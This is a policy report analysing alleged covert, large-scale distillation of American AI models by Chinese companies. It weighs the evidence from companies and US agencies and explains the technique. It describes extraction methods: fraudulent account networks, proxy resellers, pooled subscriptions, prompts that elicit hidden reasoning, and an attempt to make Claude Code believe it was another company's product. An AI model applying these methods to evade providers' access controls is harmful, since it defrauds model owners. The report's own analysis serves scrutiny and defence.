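# Deterring industrial-scale distillation of AI models by state-backed actors, and the case against banning open-weight models

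## What is distillation, and when does it become objectionable?

Distillation means training one artificial intelligence (AI) model, called the student, on the outputs of another, usually stronger model, called the teacher. Developers have used the method for more than a decade, mostly to make small, cheap versions of their own large models. In 2026 it became a dispute between governments. That February, in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese rivals of using about 24,000 fake accounts to covertly collect answers from its Claude models and train their own models on them. In September three US security agencies made a similar charge against six Chinese companies, according to Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026). Several of the accused companies publish their models for anyone to download,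 so the dispute over copying has become mixed up with a debate over whether Americans should keep using Chinese models at all.

### How a student learns from a teacher

A language model predicts text. Its behaviour depends on its weights, billions or trillions of numbers that Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race* likens to dials. Training sets those numbers. In the first stage, pretraining, an algorithm adjusts the weights to make the model better at predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a vast quantity of text. The resulting model can continue almost any passage but does not reliably follow instructions. To correct this, the developer fine-tunes the model on examples, training it to reproduce good responses to prompts. In reinforcement learning, which usually comes last, the model attempts tasks and an algorithm makes high-scoring behaviour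 more likely. The scores may come from a software test, a person or another model.

Good examples are slow and expensive for people to write, but a strong model can produce thousands of them. Distillation now consists mostly of using a strong model this way.

Distillation originally meant something more exact. *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, 2015), which built on earlier work by Rich Caruana and his collaborators, studied models that sort images and sounds into classes. Such a model gives every class a probability, and the probabilities of the wrong classes are informative. For example, a picture of a BMW has a tiny chance of being mistaken for a garbage truck, but a far smaller chance of being mistaken for a carrot. A student trained on all the teacher's probabilities learns something about how the teacher generalises, which it couldn't learn from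 the label "BMW" alone.

The trouble is that a well-trained teacher is so confident that the small probabilities almost vanish. Hinton and his co-authors therefore softened them with a "temperature", T. If the teacher's raw score for class *i* is *v<sub>i</sub>*, its softened probability is

$$p_i(T)=\frac{e^{v_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{v_j/T}}$$

Take invented scores of 10 for BMW, 4 for garbage truck and 0 for carrot. At T = 1 the probabilities are about 99.7%, 0.25% and 0.005%. At T = 5 they are roughly 70%, 21% and 9%, and the student can see the ordering. The student computes its own probabilities *q<sub>i</sub>*(T) in the same way, and training minimises a weighted sum of two losses:

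$$L=\lambda\,T^2\Big(-\sum_i p_i(T)\log q_i(T)\Big)+(1-\lambda)\big(-\log q_c(1)\big)$$

The first bracket is smallest when the student's softened probabilities match the teacher's. The second is the ordinary penalty for giving a low probability to the correct class, *c*. In the paper's experiments, the best results generally came from giving the second much less weight. The factor T² keeps the balance between the two from shifting when the temperature changes, because the learning signal from the softened part shrinks as T rises.

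On a standard test of handwritten digits, their large network made 67 errors and a smaller one, trained alone, made 146. When the smaller network was trained to match the large network's outputs at T = 20, it made 74. They then removed every 3 from a student's training data. The student still recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test after they corrected a single number, its built-in bias against answering "3". They tuned that correction on the test itself, which inflates the figure slightly. The student had learned what a 3 looks like from the probabilities the teacher assigned to images of other digits.

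An outsider can rarely do this with a commercial language model. The owner sells access through an application programming interface (API), the channel by which software sends requests to the model, and what normally comes back is text, without the full table of probabilities behind each word. So the student's maker falls back on fine-tuning, with the teacher as the author of the examples. For a prompt *x* and a teacher's answer made of tokens *y*<sub>1</sub>, *y*<sub>2</sub> and so on, the loss is simply

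$$L=-\sum_t \log q(y_t \mid x, y_1,\dots,y_{t-1})$$

Each token is one draw from the teacher's distribution, so a single answer carries far less information than the softened probabilities would. A large number of answers makes up some of the difference. RLHF Book's *Synthetic Data and Modern Post-training Methods* lists two meanings of "distillation". The technical meaning is matching the teacher's whole distribution. The colloquial meaning, which is the one at issue in the political dispute, is training a weaker model on a stronger model's outputs.

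### What the student's maker collects

Suppose the prompt asks how long a full 240-litre tank, draining at 8 litres a minute, will take to become a quarter full. The teacher replies that a quarter is 60 litres, so 180 litres must drain, which takes 22.5 minutes. A script saves the question as the input and the reply as the target, and in fine-tuning the student learns to produce that target from that input. Real projects differ mainly in size and refinement. *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (AsiaOne, 2026), a Reuters investigation, describes a 2024 paper in which researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model, translated them with another OpenAI model, and ended up with 10,750 bilingual examples for further training Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B.

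Answers are the easiest output to collect, but reasoning traces are more useful for training. Recent models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and a student model trained on those steps learns how to work through a problem as well as what the answer is. In the tank example, the trace might include a first attempt that works out when the tank is empty, then the correction. Open datasets give an idea of how much text this adds. Stanford's Alpaca dataset, from 2023, had 52,000 prompts and about 10 million tokens, or about 190 tokens per prompt. OpenThoughts 3, a 2025 dataset built for reasoning, had 1.2 million prompts and about 10 billion tokens, or more than 8,000 per prompt.

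Owners of closed models often withhold the raw trace for this reason. Anthropic describes one workaround, in which prompts gave Claude a finished answer and asked it to write out, step by step, the reasoning that might have led there. In *How distillation is used today*, Nathan Lambert says he thinks this reasoning is the most important part of the data, which would be very hard to train on without it. Lambert has helped build the open Olmo models at the research institute Ai2, so he knows the process first-hand, and he also has a stake in keeping distillation respectable.

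The teacher can also grade the student's answers. Suppose the student does the sum itself and wrongly answers 30 minutes. Its maker sends the question, the wrong answer and a marking scheme to the teacher, which returns a score of, say, 2 out of 10. The record is that score, and reinforcement learning uses it to make the mistake less likely. The student never needs to see the teacher's own answer. Anthropic says that DeepSeek used Claude this way. Lambert doubts that it helped DeepSeek much, since model graders are unreliable and the best ones cost too much to consult throughout training. An early Reuters report, carried in The News' *OpenAI warns US lawmakers over DeepSeek AI threat*, defined distillation only as grading, which leaves out the forms that Lambert considers important.

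Distillation does not give a developer the teacher's weights. For a leading model, the weights are a file of probably several terabytes, and a thief would have to break in and copy it. In *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* (2026), Helen Toner, who heads a security research centre at Georgetown University and once sat on OpenAI's board, said that distillation lets a developer speed up or skip some phases of building a model but cannot steal one wholesale.

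### Five situations, one technique

The training step looks the same whoever performs it, but cases differ in who owns the teacher model and how the student model's developer obtained the teacher's outputs.

It is uncontroversial for a company to distil its own models. Google makes its fast, cheap Gemini Flash models from larger Gemini models, as Toner noted, and Anthropic calls the practice routine. Companies also distil models during training. According to Lambert's summary of recent recipes, the makers of MAI-Thinking-1 first train three specialist models by reinforcement learning and then fine-tune one model on the specialists' traces.

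Licensed distillation is hardly more controversial. The Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), an issue brief from the leading developers' industry body, gives the example of an owner authorising distillation to adapt a model to a specialised field such as the life sciences. Academic distillation is often less formally authorised, but Toner told the Senate that most people in the field regard it as legitimate so long as the academics are not building a commercial competitor.

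A developer can also distil an open-weight model, one whose weights can be downloaded. With the weights, the developer doesn't need an API and can see the model's full probabilities, so it can use the 2015 method. Any limits come from the licence. American developers often distil open-weight models. According to *The distillation panic*, an essay in Lambert's newsletter Interconnects, Nvidia's latest Nemotron models are largely distilled from Chinese ones.

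The case is less clear when a customer breaks the terms of service. OpenAI restricts the use of its outputs to develop competing models, with some exceptions, and Anthropic has a similar rule. A customer may sign up under its own name, pay its bills and still train a competing model on the outputs. Lambert writes that the companies have mostly not enforced these clauses, and that many start-ups and research groups have very likely ignored them. In court, OpenAI's lawyer asked Elon Musk whether his company xAI had distilled from OpenAI. Musk replied that AI companies generally do this to one another, and answered "Partly" when pressed for a yes.

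Covert mass collection adds deception to the breach. Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, so a Chinese developer that wants its outputs in bulk has to hide its identity. Proxy resellers make this possible by selling access to customers the model's owner does not serve. Anthropic describes one network that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the collection in with ordinary customers' requests. An instruction to act as an expert data analyst and show complete reasoning may look harmless on its own, but not when tens of thousands of variations arrive from hundreds of coordinated accounts. A reseller's involvement proves little by itself, however. SCSP's *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, which is otherwise harshly critical of the Chinese companies, cautions that not every customer of such a service is distilling.

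The dispute is, or should be, about this last kind of conduct. In *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI*, Fedasiuk (2026) calls on Washington to sanction the companies responsible, but he objects to their systematic fraud rather than to distillation itself. He regards distillation as a standard method that no government could ban in practice, because any legitimate customer can rearrange a model's outputs into training data. Lambert fears such sanctions but agrees that the fraud is the wrong.

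The *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026*, as introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in April, defines a "model extraction attack" by three alternative tests: getting around access controls, using false credentials, or violating terms that forbid training another model on the outputs. A foreign customer that gave its real name but broke those terms would therefore meet the definition. The Center for Data Innovation's *How to Fix the AI Model Theft Bill* (2026) broadly supports the bill but criticises the definition as too broad for this reason. An American company that broke the same terms would escape, because the bill seeks to identify only foreign entities.

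It is also hard to say where distillation stops. Lambert gives the example of a team that uses a GPT model to create training data for a small tool that converts PDFs to clean text, runs the tool over a large number of documents, and trains a new model from scratch on the results. On a strict reading of the colloquial definition, the new model is not distilled from GPT, because its immediate teacher was the tool. A rule that counted every such indirect link as distillation would cover a large share of the industry, including American companies.

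The parties use different terms for the practice, and the choice matters. Anthropic writes of "distillation attacks". The White House prefers "adversarial distillation" and the House bill uses "model extraction attacks", as Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* records. The security agencies put "industrial-scale distillation campaigns" in the title of their September advisory but accept in the text that distillation is a legitimate research technique, according to Intelligence Community News' *NSA, FBI, and CISA warn of China-based AI distillation campaigns*. Lambert prefers "jailbreaking or abuse", for fear that the word "attack" will be applied to everyone who distils anything. When US officials raised the matter in Chengdu in July, their Chinese counterparts defended distillation as a standard technique and said they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft, according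 to a US official's account in AsiaOne. That is a fair defence of distillation, but it doesn't address the complaint about false accounts. To keep the two issues separate, this report uses "extraction campaign" to mean the large-scale, covert collection of a closed model's outputs, against its owner's rules, to train a rival, and "operator" to mean the company or other body that runs such a campaign.

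### Open-weight and closed models

A closed model, such as GPT or Claude, stays on its owner's servers, and customers can use it only through the owner's app or API. The developer of an open-weight model posts the trained weights, and anyone with enough hardware can then run the model privately, study it or train it further. The equipment for running the most capable ones at full capacity costs millions of dollars, according to Webster's *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (2026). Releasing the weights alone does not make a model open source in the strict sense, which also requires releasing the training code and data (Takshashila Institution, *Why Is China Giving Away Its AI Models?*, 2026). Once the weights are published, the developer cannot recall the copies, even if it stops offering the model.

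Chinese companies give away models that can cost tens or hundreds of millions of dollars to train partly because they are short of computing power. DeepSeek's founder told investors in May that China had 5% of American computing power, according to *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026). A company with too little computing power struggles to serve many users while training its next model, and publishing the weights lets others run the current model for those users. It also lets Chinese chipmakers tune their hardware to a leading model.

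Trust and fame are also reasons for Chinese companies to release open models. Zhipu, also known as Z.ai, kept its flagship model closed in 2024 but switched to open releases after the open release of R1 in January 2025 made DeepSeek famous. Zhipu's product director, Li Zixuan, said that Americans would not accept a Chinese company's API, so openness was the only way into their market. Openness seems to have worked for other Chinese companies too. By March 2026 developers had made more than 100,000 derivatives of Alibaba's Qwen models, according to *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), and *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* (Hsiao, 2026) reported that prominent American developers were building products on Chinese models. Chinese developers have borrowed from American models too, and many had earlier started from Llama, the open-weight model of the American company Meta,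 according to Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* (2025).

The Chinese state encourages this, and Xi Jinping praised openness in a speech in July 2026. Stanford HAI judges that official support is substantial but not the only cause of the models' success. Companies still seem to have a choice about whether to release their weights. ByteDance keeps its Doubao models closed. Alibaba has a large cloud business and so has more to gain from selling access. It held back the strongest version of Qwen 3.6, then published the weights of its top model again with Qwen 3.8 and asked outside hosts for a share of their revenue.

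## Who runs the large extraction campaigns, and how strong is the evidence?

American companies and agencies have publicly accused six Chinese operators: DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, MiniMax, Alibaba, StepFun and Z.ai. There is fairly good evidence that people at several of them covertly collected answers from American models in bulk, although almost all of it is in records that outsiders cannot inspect. There is much weaker evidence that a particular Chinese model owes its abilities to a particular American one, or that the Chinese state is behind the collection.

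### What OpenAI and Anthropic reported

OpenAI suspected DeepSeek for a year before writing to Congress. Soon after DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, OpenAI and its partner Microsoft began to investigate whether DeepSeek had obtained OpenAI's data without permission, according to a Bloomberg report carried by the Taipei Times (2026). American industry leaders also told the House select committee on China that DeepSeek employees had used aliases and international banking channels to buy "dozens" of accounts for leading US models, CyberScoop reported.

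On 12 February 2026 OpenAI sent the same committee a letter alleging that the collection had continued and become harder to spot. The company said it had seen accounts "associated with DeepSeek employees" reach its models through third-party routers that hid where requests came from. According to The News, it said it knew that DeepSeek employees had written code to automatically collect outputs for distillation. In the letter, OpenAI also described networks of unauthorised resellers and linked most of the distillation it had seen to China and occasional cases to Russia.

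*OpenAI Alleges China's DeepSeek Stole its Intellectual Property* (2026), a brief from the Washington think tank FDD, treats the letter as new evidence and says OpenAI published it. The evidence is limited because the letter gives OpenAI's conclusions without the account records behind them, and press reports on the letter give no totals for accounts or requests. Every business customer of an API also writes code to send requests to a model, so the accusation depends on the hidden routes and on OpenAI's judgement of what the outputs were for.

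On 23 February, Anthropic reported more than 16 million exchanges (each a request and its reply) through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, and attributed them to three companies. In June it named a fourth, Alibaba, in a letter to two senators.

| Accused operator | Exchanges with Claude | What the requests sought | Grounds for the attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | reasoning, grading of answers, politically safe replies | coordinated traffic, shared payment methods, metadata traced to specific researchers |
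| Moonshot AI | over 3.4 million | multi-step tasks with tools, coding, computer use, vision | metadata that matched the public profiles of senior staff |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | coding and tool use | metadata, infrastructure, timing that fitted the company's public product plans |
| Alibaba | over 28.8 million | software engineering, multi-step reasoning | none given in press reports of the letter |

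DeepSeek attracted most of the political attention, but it accounts for less than 1% of the February total. MiniMax accounts for about four-fifths.

Anthropic said it had "high confidence" in each of the February attributions. It relied on network addresses, request metadata, signs that accounts shared infrastructure, and in some cases corroboration from other companies that had seen the same actors on their platforms. The MiniMax case is the most detailed because Anthropic caught the campaign while it was running, before MiniMax had released the model it was training. When Anthropic released a new Claude model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. That fits a campaign to collect the best outputs available, though many ordinary programmers also switch to a new model on its first day.

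Some requests in the much smaller DeepSeek campaign are harder to explain innocently. They asked Claude for censorship-safe alternatives to questions about dissidents, party leaders and authoritarianism. Few programmers need thousands of these alternatives, but a company would if it had to train a chatbot to steer away from such subjects. Anthropic thought this was the likely purpose.

The accusation against Alibaba is larger and less well documented. Anthropic made it in a letter dated 10 June to Tim Scott and Elizabeth Warren, the senior Republican and Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, before a hearing on AI. According to a Reuters report carried by Euronext, Anthropic blamed "operators affiliated with Alibaba" and with Qwen, Alibaba's AI laboratory, for a campaign that ran from 22 April to 5 June and used almost 25,000 fraudulent accounts. The alleged campaign averaged about 640,000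 exchanges a day, or 26 per account. White House officials also received the accusation, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running the largest distillation campaign yet against Claude*. "Affiliated" could cover employees, contractors or a supplier of training data, and the difference would matter a good deal to anyone deciding whom to punish.

### How resold access hides the customer

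Anthropic does not sell Claude in China or to the foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies, so none of the accused companies could open an account directly. Their accusers say the companies bought access from proxy resellers instead.

A reseller holds many accounts with the model's owner and uses them to pass on its customers' requests and return the answers. The owner sees the reseller's accounts but not the people behind them. If the owner closes one account, the reseller switches to another. Because the reseller serves many customers at once, a laboratory's requests for training data arrive mixed with other customers' homework questions and bug reports. Anthropic calls these networks "hydra clusters". Some of their traffic also goes through cloud platforms that offer the same models, so no single company sees all of it.

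Pooling subscriptions is a related practice. American companies sell premium subscriptions at a flat monthly price, assuming that one person will use each. The September advisory from the US security agencies alleges that Chinese companies buy them in bulk and share them across teams of developers, which costs less than paying for each request.

These arrangements make both the attribution and the count of exchanges less certain. A network address may lead only to the reseller. Anthropic says it used metadata to trace requests further, in some cases to individual researchers at DeepSeek, but it has not explained how requests made through a proxy carried identifying metadata. To count 13 million exchanges for MiniMax, Anthropic had to separate MiniMax's requests from those of anyone else using the same accounts. It has not said how many of the 24,000 accounts belonged to the large mixed network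 described earlier.

### What outsiders can check

Outsiders can check very little of the evidence. Anthropic wrote that it was publishing its findings "to make the evidence available to everyone with a stake in the outcome", but it published only totals, a description of its methods and one approximated prompt. It gave the technical indicators to other AI companies, cloud providers and the authorities. Anthropic has decent reasons to withhold the indicators and the logs from the public, since the logs contain other customers' data and would show the operators how they were caught. But no outside auditor appears to have examined the logs and reported on them, though one could do so without publishing them.

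An audit would be useful because some of the traffic may be ordinary use. Chinese software engineers want to use Claude for their work and cannot legally buy it. An afternoon of programming with an AI agent can produce hundreds of exchanges, so the February average of roughly 670 per account is not remarkable in itself. The US agencies say that MiniMax used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, for internal software development as well as for distillation. Such internal use would still break Anthropic's rules, but it is not an extraction campaign. Anthropic says the volume, structure and narrow focus of the requests were distinct from normal use. This is probably right for most of the traffic, given how repetitive Anthropic says the prompts were, but it doesn't establish how many of the 16 million exchanges became training data. The true number could be lower than 16 million, or higher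 if some accounts escaped detection.

Researchers can also study the student models, several of which they can download. FDD noted developers' claims that an updated version of R1, released in mid-2025, had drawn on Google's Gemini models. Resemblance of this kind is weak evidence, because the web is now full of AI-written text and any developer that trains on web pages will absorb some of it. DeepSeek made this point in its defence. When *Nature* published the R1 paper in September 2025, the company's researchers told the referees that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models, though the underlying model would have taken in AI-written text already on the internet. This is the most direct denial from any of the six companies, and it covers only one model and one kind of data. Yusuf Mahmood of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the Trump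 administration, nonetheless treats the R1 paper as support for the charge. He told the House committee in April 2026 that DeepSeek had described using external data to improve R1, but "external data" could mean many things besides OpenAI's answers.

The companies making the accusations also stand to gain from them. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) pointed out that companies with closed models benefit when open-weight ones come under scrutiny. It also reported a warning from David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, that the result could be regulatory capture. Sacks had himself accused DeepSeek in 2025, telling Fox News that there was "substantial evidence" that it had distilled OpenAI's models. Osmonbekov (2026), writing in Fortune, connected the Alibaba accusation with Anthropic's planned sale of shares, since investors would want to know whether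 rivals could copy the company's lead. Anthropic also used its February disclosure to argue for tighter controls on chip exports, a policy it already supported.

These interests justify auditing the logs, but they are not a good reason to think the companies made the story up. OpenAI and Anthropic reported similar conduct by DeepSeek on two separate platforms within a fortnight. Both had to admit that their defences had let it through, which could damage their reputation with customers who rely on them for security. Google reported the same general type of attack that month, involving 100,000 queries to Gemini, according to Lawfare. The companies deserve to be believed that covert, large-scale collection took place, though their exact totals deserve less confidence.

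### The US government's accusations

In a White House memo of 23 April 2026, Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science and technology adviser, wrote that "foreign entities, principally based in China", were running deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns against American models. He mentioned "tens of thousands" of proxy accounts, a figure of the same order as Anthropic's. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) noted that the memo came out the month before Trump was due in Beijing to seek economic concessions. According to TechRadar's *‘Extraction and distillation’*, the State Department then sent a cable warning governments around the world about DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax by name. Anthropic had named the same three companies in February. Repetition by officials adds weight only if they have seen new evidence, and neither document is known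 to contain any.

On 22 July Kratsios made a more specific charge, alleging that Moonshot had targeted Claude Fable 5, then Anthropic's most powerful model, through large-scale covert distillation. Moonshot had just released Kimi K3, an open-weight model with 2.8 trillion parameters (weights) that performed very well at coding and reasoning. Chow (2026), in *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*, reported that Kratsios presented no evidence that Fable's outputs had gone into K3, and that AI researchers disagreed about whether the timing allowed it.

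Randy Xian, a Moonshot employee, argued on X that the timing disproved the accusation. He wrote that Fable had gone public on 1 July and K3 had launched on 15 July, so Moonshot must, he said sarcastically, have trained a new frontier model in 15 days and deserved a Guinness World Record. *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) quoted his post and several experts who called the accusation "political" or "reckless". Both articles appeared in the *South China Morning Post*, which Alibaba bought in 2016.

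Xian's argument is weak because distillation doesn't require pretraining a model of that size in a fortnight, which nobody could do. A developer can pretrain a model over several months and add a new teacher's outputs during fine-tuning, near the end. If Anthropic is right about MiniMax, an operator can switch to a new teacher within a day. The window was also probably longer than 15 days. eWeek's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses* reports that restrictions on Fable 5 began on 12 June, which implies that some customers already had it, a month or more before K3 came out. Still, a few weeks with interrupted access is not long to collect data, clean it and train on it. Moonshot could have used some of Fable's outputs in K3, but K3 could hardly have been based mainly on them. Only Moonshot's training records or Anthropic's logs for those weeks could show whether it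 used any.

The fullest official account followed on 8 September 2026, when the National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the FBI published a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*. The agencies accuse six companies of extracting billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since at least late 2024, and call distillation the core of these companies' strategy. They also recommend defences to the American developers.

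For each company, the advisory names the American models involved and the skills sought. The agencies say Moonshot used GPT-4o data to train Kimi K2 and "significant" Fable 5 data to train K3. This endorses Kratsios's claim, but again without volumes or dates. The advisory also says that Alibaba distilled Claude models and GPT-5 in late 2025 to improve Qwen's software engineering and customer-service dialogue, that MiniMax tried to trick Claude Code into believing it was a MiniMax product, and that StepFun drew on Claude and several versions of GPT-5 between late 2025 and early 2026. According to Stan's (2026) summary in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, Z.ai extracted billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus by mid-2026.

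Some of this goes beyond what the AI companies had published. It could have come from their private logs, from intelligence collection or from both, but the advisory's section on attribution does not identify the source. Readers therefore cannot tell whether the agencies independently confirmed Anthropic's findings or received them from Anthropic, which had said in February that it was sharing indicators with the authorities.

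### The advisory's dates do not fit

Specific claims can at least be checked, and an important one fails. The agencies write that "between late 2024 and mid-2025" DeepSeek distilled twelve American models to train R1 and V3, the general-purpose model on which R1 is built. Most of those models did not exist when DeepSeek released R1 and V3. The table compares the public release dates.

| Date | American models on the agencies' list for DeepSeek | DeepSeek's releases |
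|---|---|---|
| By December 2024 | GPT-4, GPT-4o | V3 |
| January 2025 | | R1 |
| February 2025 | Claude 3.7 | |
| March 2025 | | V3 update |
| April 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview, Gemini 2.5 Flash Preview | |
| May 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4 | R1 update |
| July 2025 | Grok 4 | |
| August 2025 | Claude Opus 4.1, GPT-5 | V3.1 |
| September 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | V3.2 (experimental) |
| December 2025 | | V3.2 |

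The table leaves out two names on the list, "GPT-4 Mini" and "GPT-4 Nano", because OpenAI has not sold models under those names. The agencies may have meant GPT-4o mini, released in 2024, or GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-4.1 nano, released in April 2025.

OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025 and Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 29 September, so DeepSeek cannot have used either model by the middle of that year, or to train R1, which was released in January and updated in May. If "V3" includes V3.1 and V3.2, and "mid-2025" is a mistake for the end of the year, DeepSeek could have used the later American models for V3.2. The statement about R1 would still be wrong for most of the models listed.

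The mistake matters most for the advisory's best-known point, that DeepSeek's figure of $5.6 million for training V3 is misleading because it leaves out the true cost of data obtained by distillation. That figure had alarmed investors in American AI companies. Turning V3 into R1 cost only $294,000 more, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*. But the $5.6 million figure comes from a technical report of December 2024, when at most three of the twelve listed models were available. DeepSeek may well have used GPT-4o outputs in V3, in which case the agencies' point would stand, but the models that came out later have no bearing on it.

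The agencies make similar mistakes elsewhere. They list Gemini 3 Pro among the sources for MiniMax's M2, but MiniMax released M2 in October 2025, a month before Google released Gemini 3 Pro. Their list for Moonshot includes GPT-oss-20b, an open-weight model that OpenAI released under a permissive licence. Distilling it requires no false account and breaks no access restriction, so it does not belong in a list of malicious extraction.

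The agencies do not appear to have issued a correction. Most likely, they compiled the lists from material covering a longer period and matched it to the most famous model in each family. That would be careless rather than dishonest, and DeepSeek may still have collected outputs from Claude or GPT. But the advisory, as it stands, doesn't prove which teacher model trained which student. A government that wanted to penalise a company on that basis would need to redo the matching.

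### What Chinese documents show

The November Reuters investigation, published by AsiaOne, adds to the evidence by drawing on Chinese documents rather than American logs. The reporters reviewed more than 300 academic papers, patents, corporate disclosures, recruitment notices and government documents, many of which other researchers could look up.

They found that distillation from American models had spread from university experiments into ordinary industrial practice. In an April 2025 paper, Alibaba researchers described using GPT-4 and GPT-4o to write training material in languages other than Chinese, refining and scoring the results, and training smaller Qwen models on them. In February 2026, researchers from Shanghai Jiao Tong University and the food-delivery company Meituan described using GPT-4o to draw up plans for teams of AI agents working on programming problems, then training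 a smaller model on those plans to organise such work. Companies had developed software to automate the process, and specialist workers prepared the material. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that the method was appealing because an expensive American model had to answer a hard question only once, and the Chinese team could then reuse the answer.

It is beyond reasonable doubt that people at Alibaba have trained models on GPT outputs, because they published the fact. The documents are much weaker evidence of covert mass collection. Researchers who name GPT-4o in a published paper are not hiding what they did with it, though they needn't say how they got access. The quantities can also be small. The Shanghai project described earlier ended with 10,750 examples, while Anthropic accuses Alibaba of 28.8 million exchanges in six weeks. An organisation is also unlikely to disclose a network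 of fraudulent accounts in a paper or patent. The Reuters review makes the accusations more plausible by showing that demand for the outputs of American models is widespread, but it cannot confirm any particular campaign.

### How the companies and Beijing have replied

The accused companies have mostly kept quiet. DeepSeek and its parent, the investment firm High-Flyer, did not immediately respond when Reuters asked about OpenAI's letter, and neither did Alibaba when Reuters asked about Anthropic's. Xian's posts were those of an employee rather than company statements. The companies' silence proves nothing, since lawyers will advise a company facing possible sanctions to say little. But it leaves the details of the February disclosure uncontested, and none of the three companies named then seems to have offered another explanation for the accounts.

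The Chinese government has said more. Its foreign ministry called the White House memo of April "slander", according to 4o4 AI, a news digest summarising an Ars Technica report. On 9 September, the day after the advisory, a commerce ministry spokesperson called the allegations groundless and without legal basis, accused Washington of seeking a monopoly over computing power, and threatened countermeasures. Chen and Li (2026) added in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, an article in the state-run *Global Times*, that the agencies had provided no evidence. That is an overstatement. The agencies made many specific assertions, but they published nothing a reader could use to verify them.

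The ministry's main defence was that everyone distils and that the United States applies a double standard. In July it had said that many American companies distilled Chinese models. Nvidia's Nemotron models show that this happens, but American companies mostly distil open-weight models, which can be used without false accounts. Musk's admission in court that xAI had partly distilled OpenAI's models supports Beijing's argument better, and American officials have not called for penalties on xAI.

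Calling the charge groundless is in some tension with calling the conduct normal. The ministry has so far neither plainly denied that Chinese companies used fake accounts to collect outputs from Claude nor defended the use of such accounts. The argument that distillation is common practice does not address whether using fake accounts to do it is acceptable.

### What "state-backed" could mean

Distillation by a private company for profit calls for a different response than distillation on behalf of a rival government. Officials can punish a company for fraud without showing that any government was involved, but calling a campaign state-backed treats it as something closer to espionage. The agencies wrote that the six companies acted "likely with Chinese government awareness". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, went further in a July statement on open-weight models, describing the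 operations as "backed by an authoritarian state" that wants to overtake the United States in AI. He gave no evidence for this in the statement, which was mainly meant to deny that Anthropic wanted a ban on open weights.

"State-backed" can mean several things, and the evidence for each is different. The state may have directed the campaigns, paid for them, or known of them and let them continue. People also use the term for companies that the state could command, or whose products its army later uses.

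No public evidence shows that the Chinese state directs these campaigns. Reuters found that Chinese government documents encourage distillation but do not instruct companies to distil American models. In January 2026, eight Chinese agencies issued a policy package on AI in manufacturing that included guidance supporting model training, fine-tuning and distillation for industry. A factory could follow that guidance by distilling Qwen, a Chinese model. No ministry would publish an order to defraud an American company, so the absence of one from public files is only weak evidence that none exists. The US agencies' summary is more informative, because they have access to secret intelligence and strong reason to report state direction if they had found it, yet they alleged only that the Chinese government was likely aware of the campaigns. They may be protecting a source, but it would be a mistake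 to assume so.

Evidence of state funding is nearly as scarce. Chinese AI companies receive official help that Stanford HAI judged to be substantial, and the House committee's investigation of DeepSeek pointed to ties with state-linked bodies such as Zhejiang Lab. Shanghai Jiao Tong is a public university, so the state helps pay for some of the research that openly distils American models. But no published source traces public money to a network of fraudulent accounts. If general subsidies were enough to make a company state-backed, almost every large technology company in China would qualify, whether or not it had ever used Claude.

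Awareness is the best-supported of the three, at least for 2026. The agencies do not explain why they think it likely for the earlier period, but from February newspapers around the world reported the accusations, and in July American officials raised them directly with Chinese regulators in Chengdu. The regulators made no concrete commitments. Alibaba's alleged campaign had taken place before that meeting, beginning two months after Anthropic's first disclosure. If Anthropic is right about that campaign, Beijing had good reason to suspect that companies under its supervision were doing this and took no visible step to stop them. That amounts to toleration, which this report's definition of "state-backed" includes. This is still an inference, because officials may have known about the accusations without knowing whether they were true. They may have believed the companies' assurances, or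 regarded the matter as a foreign firm's problem with its own terms of service.

The Chinese government could certainly compel these companies to help it. The National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations to support state intelligence work, and Chinese courts offer little protection to a company that refuses. Anthropic alluded to this sort of power in its February disclosure when it mentioned laboratories "subject to the control of the Chinese Communist Party". The law is a reason to worry about where extracted capabilities might end up, but because it applies equally to companies that nobody has accused, it is not evidence of who decided to extract them.

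Military use is better documented, at least for DeepSeek. In January 2026 John Moolenaar, chairman of the House Select Committee on China, wrote to the commerce secretary that documents showed Nvidia had given technical support for a DeepSeek model that the People's Liberation Army later used in its systems (*Moolenaar*, 2026). FDD adds that the army uses DeepSeek's models in its healthcare system. But an army can download an open-weight model without having had any part in making it. To connect military use with an extraction campaign, investigators would also have to show that the abilities the army relies on came from an American model.

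Amodei's sentence is therefore defensible if "backed" means tolerated. Most readers would probably take it to mean ordered or paid for, which the evidence doesn't support.

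## How much does extraction help a rival developer?

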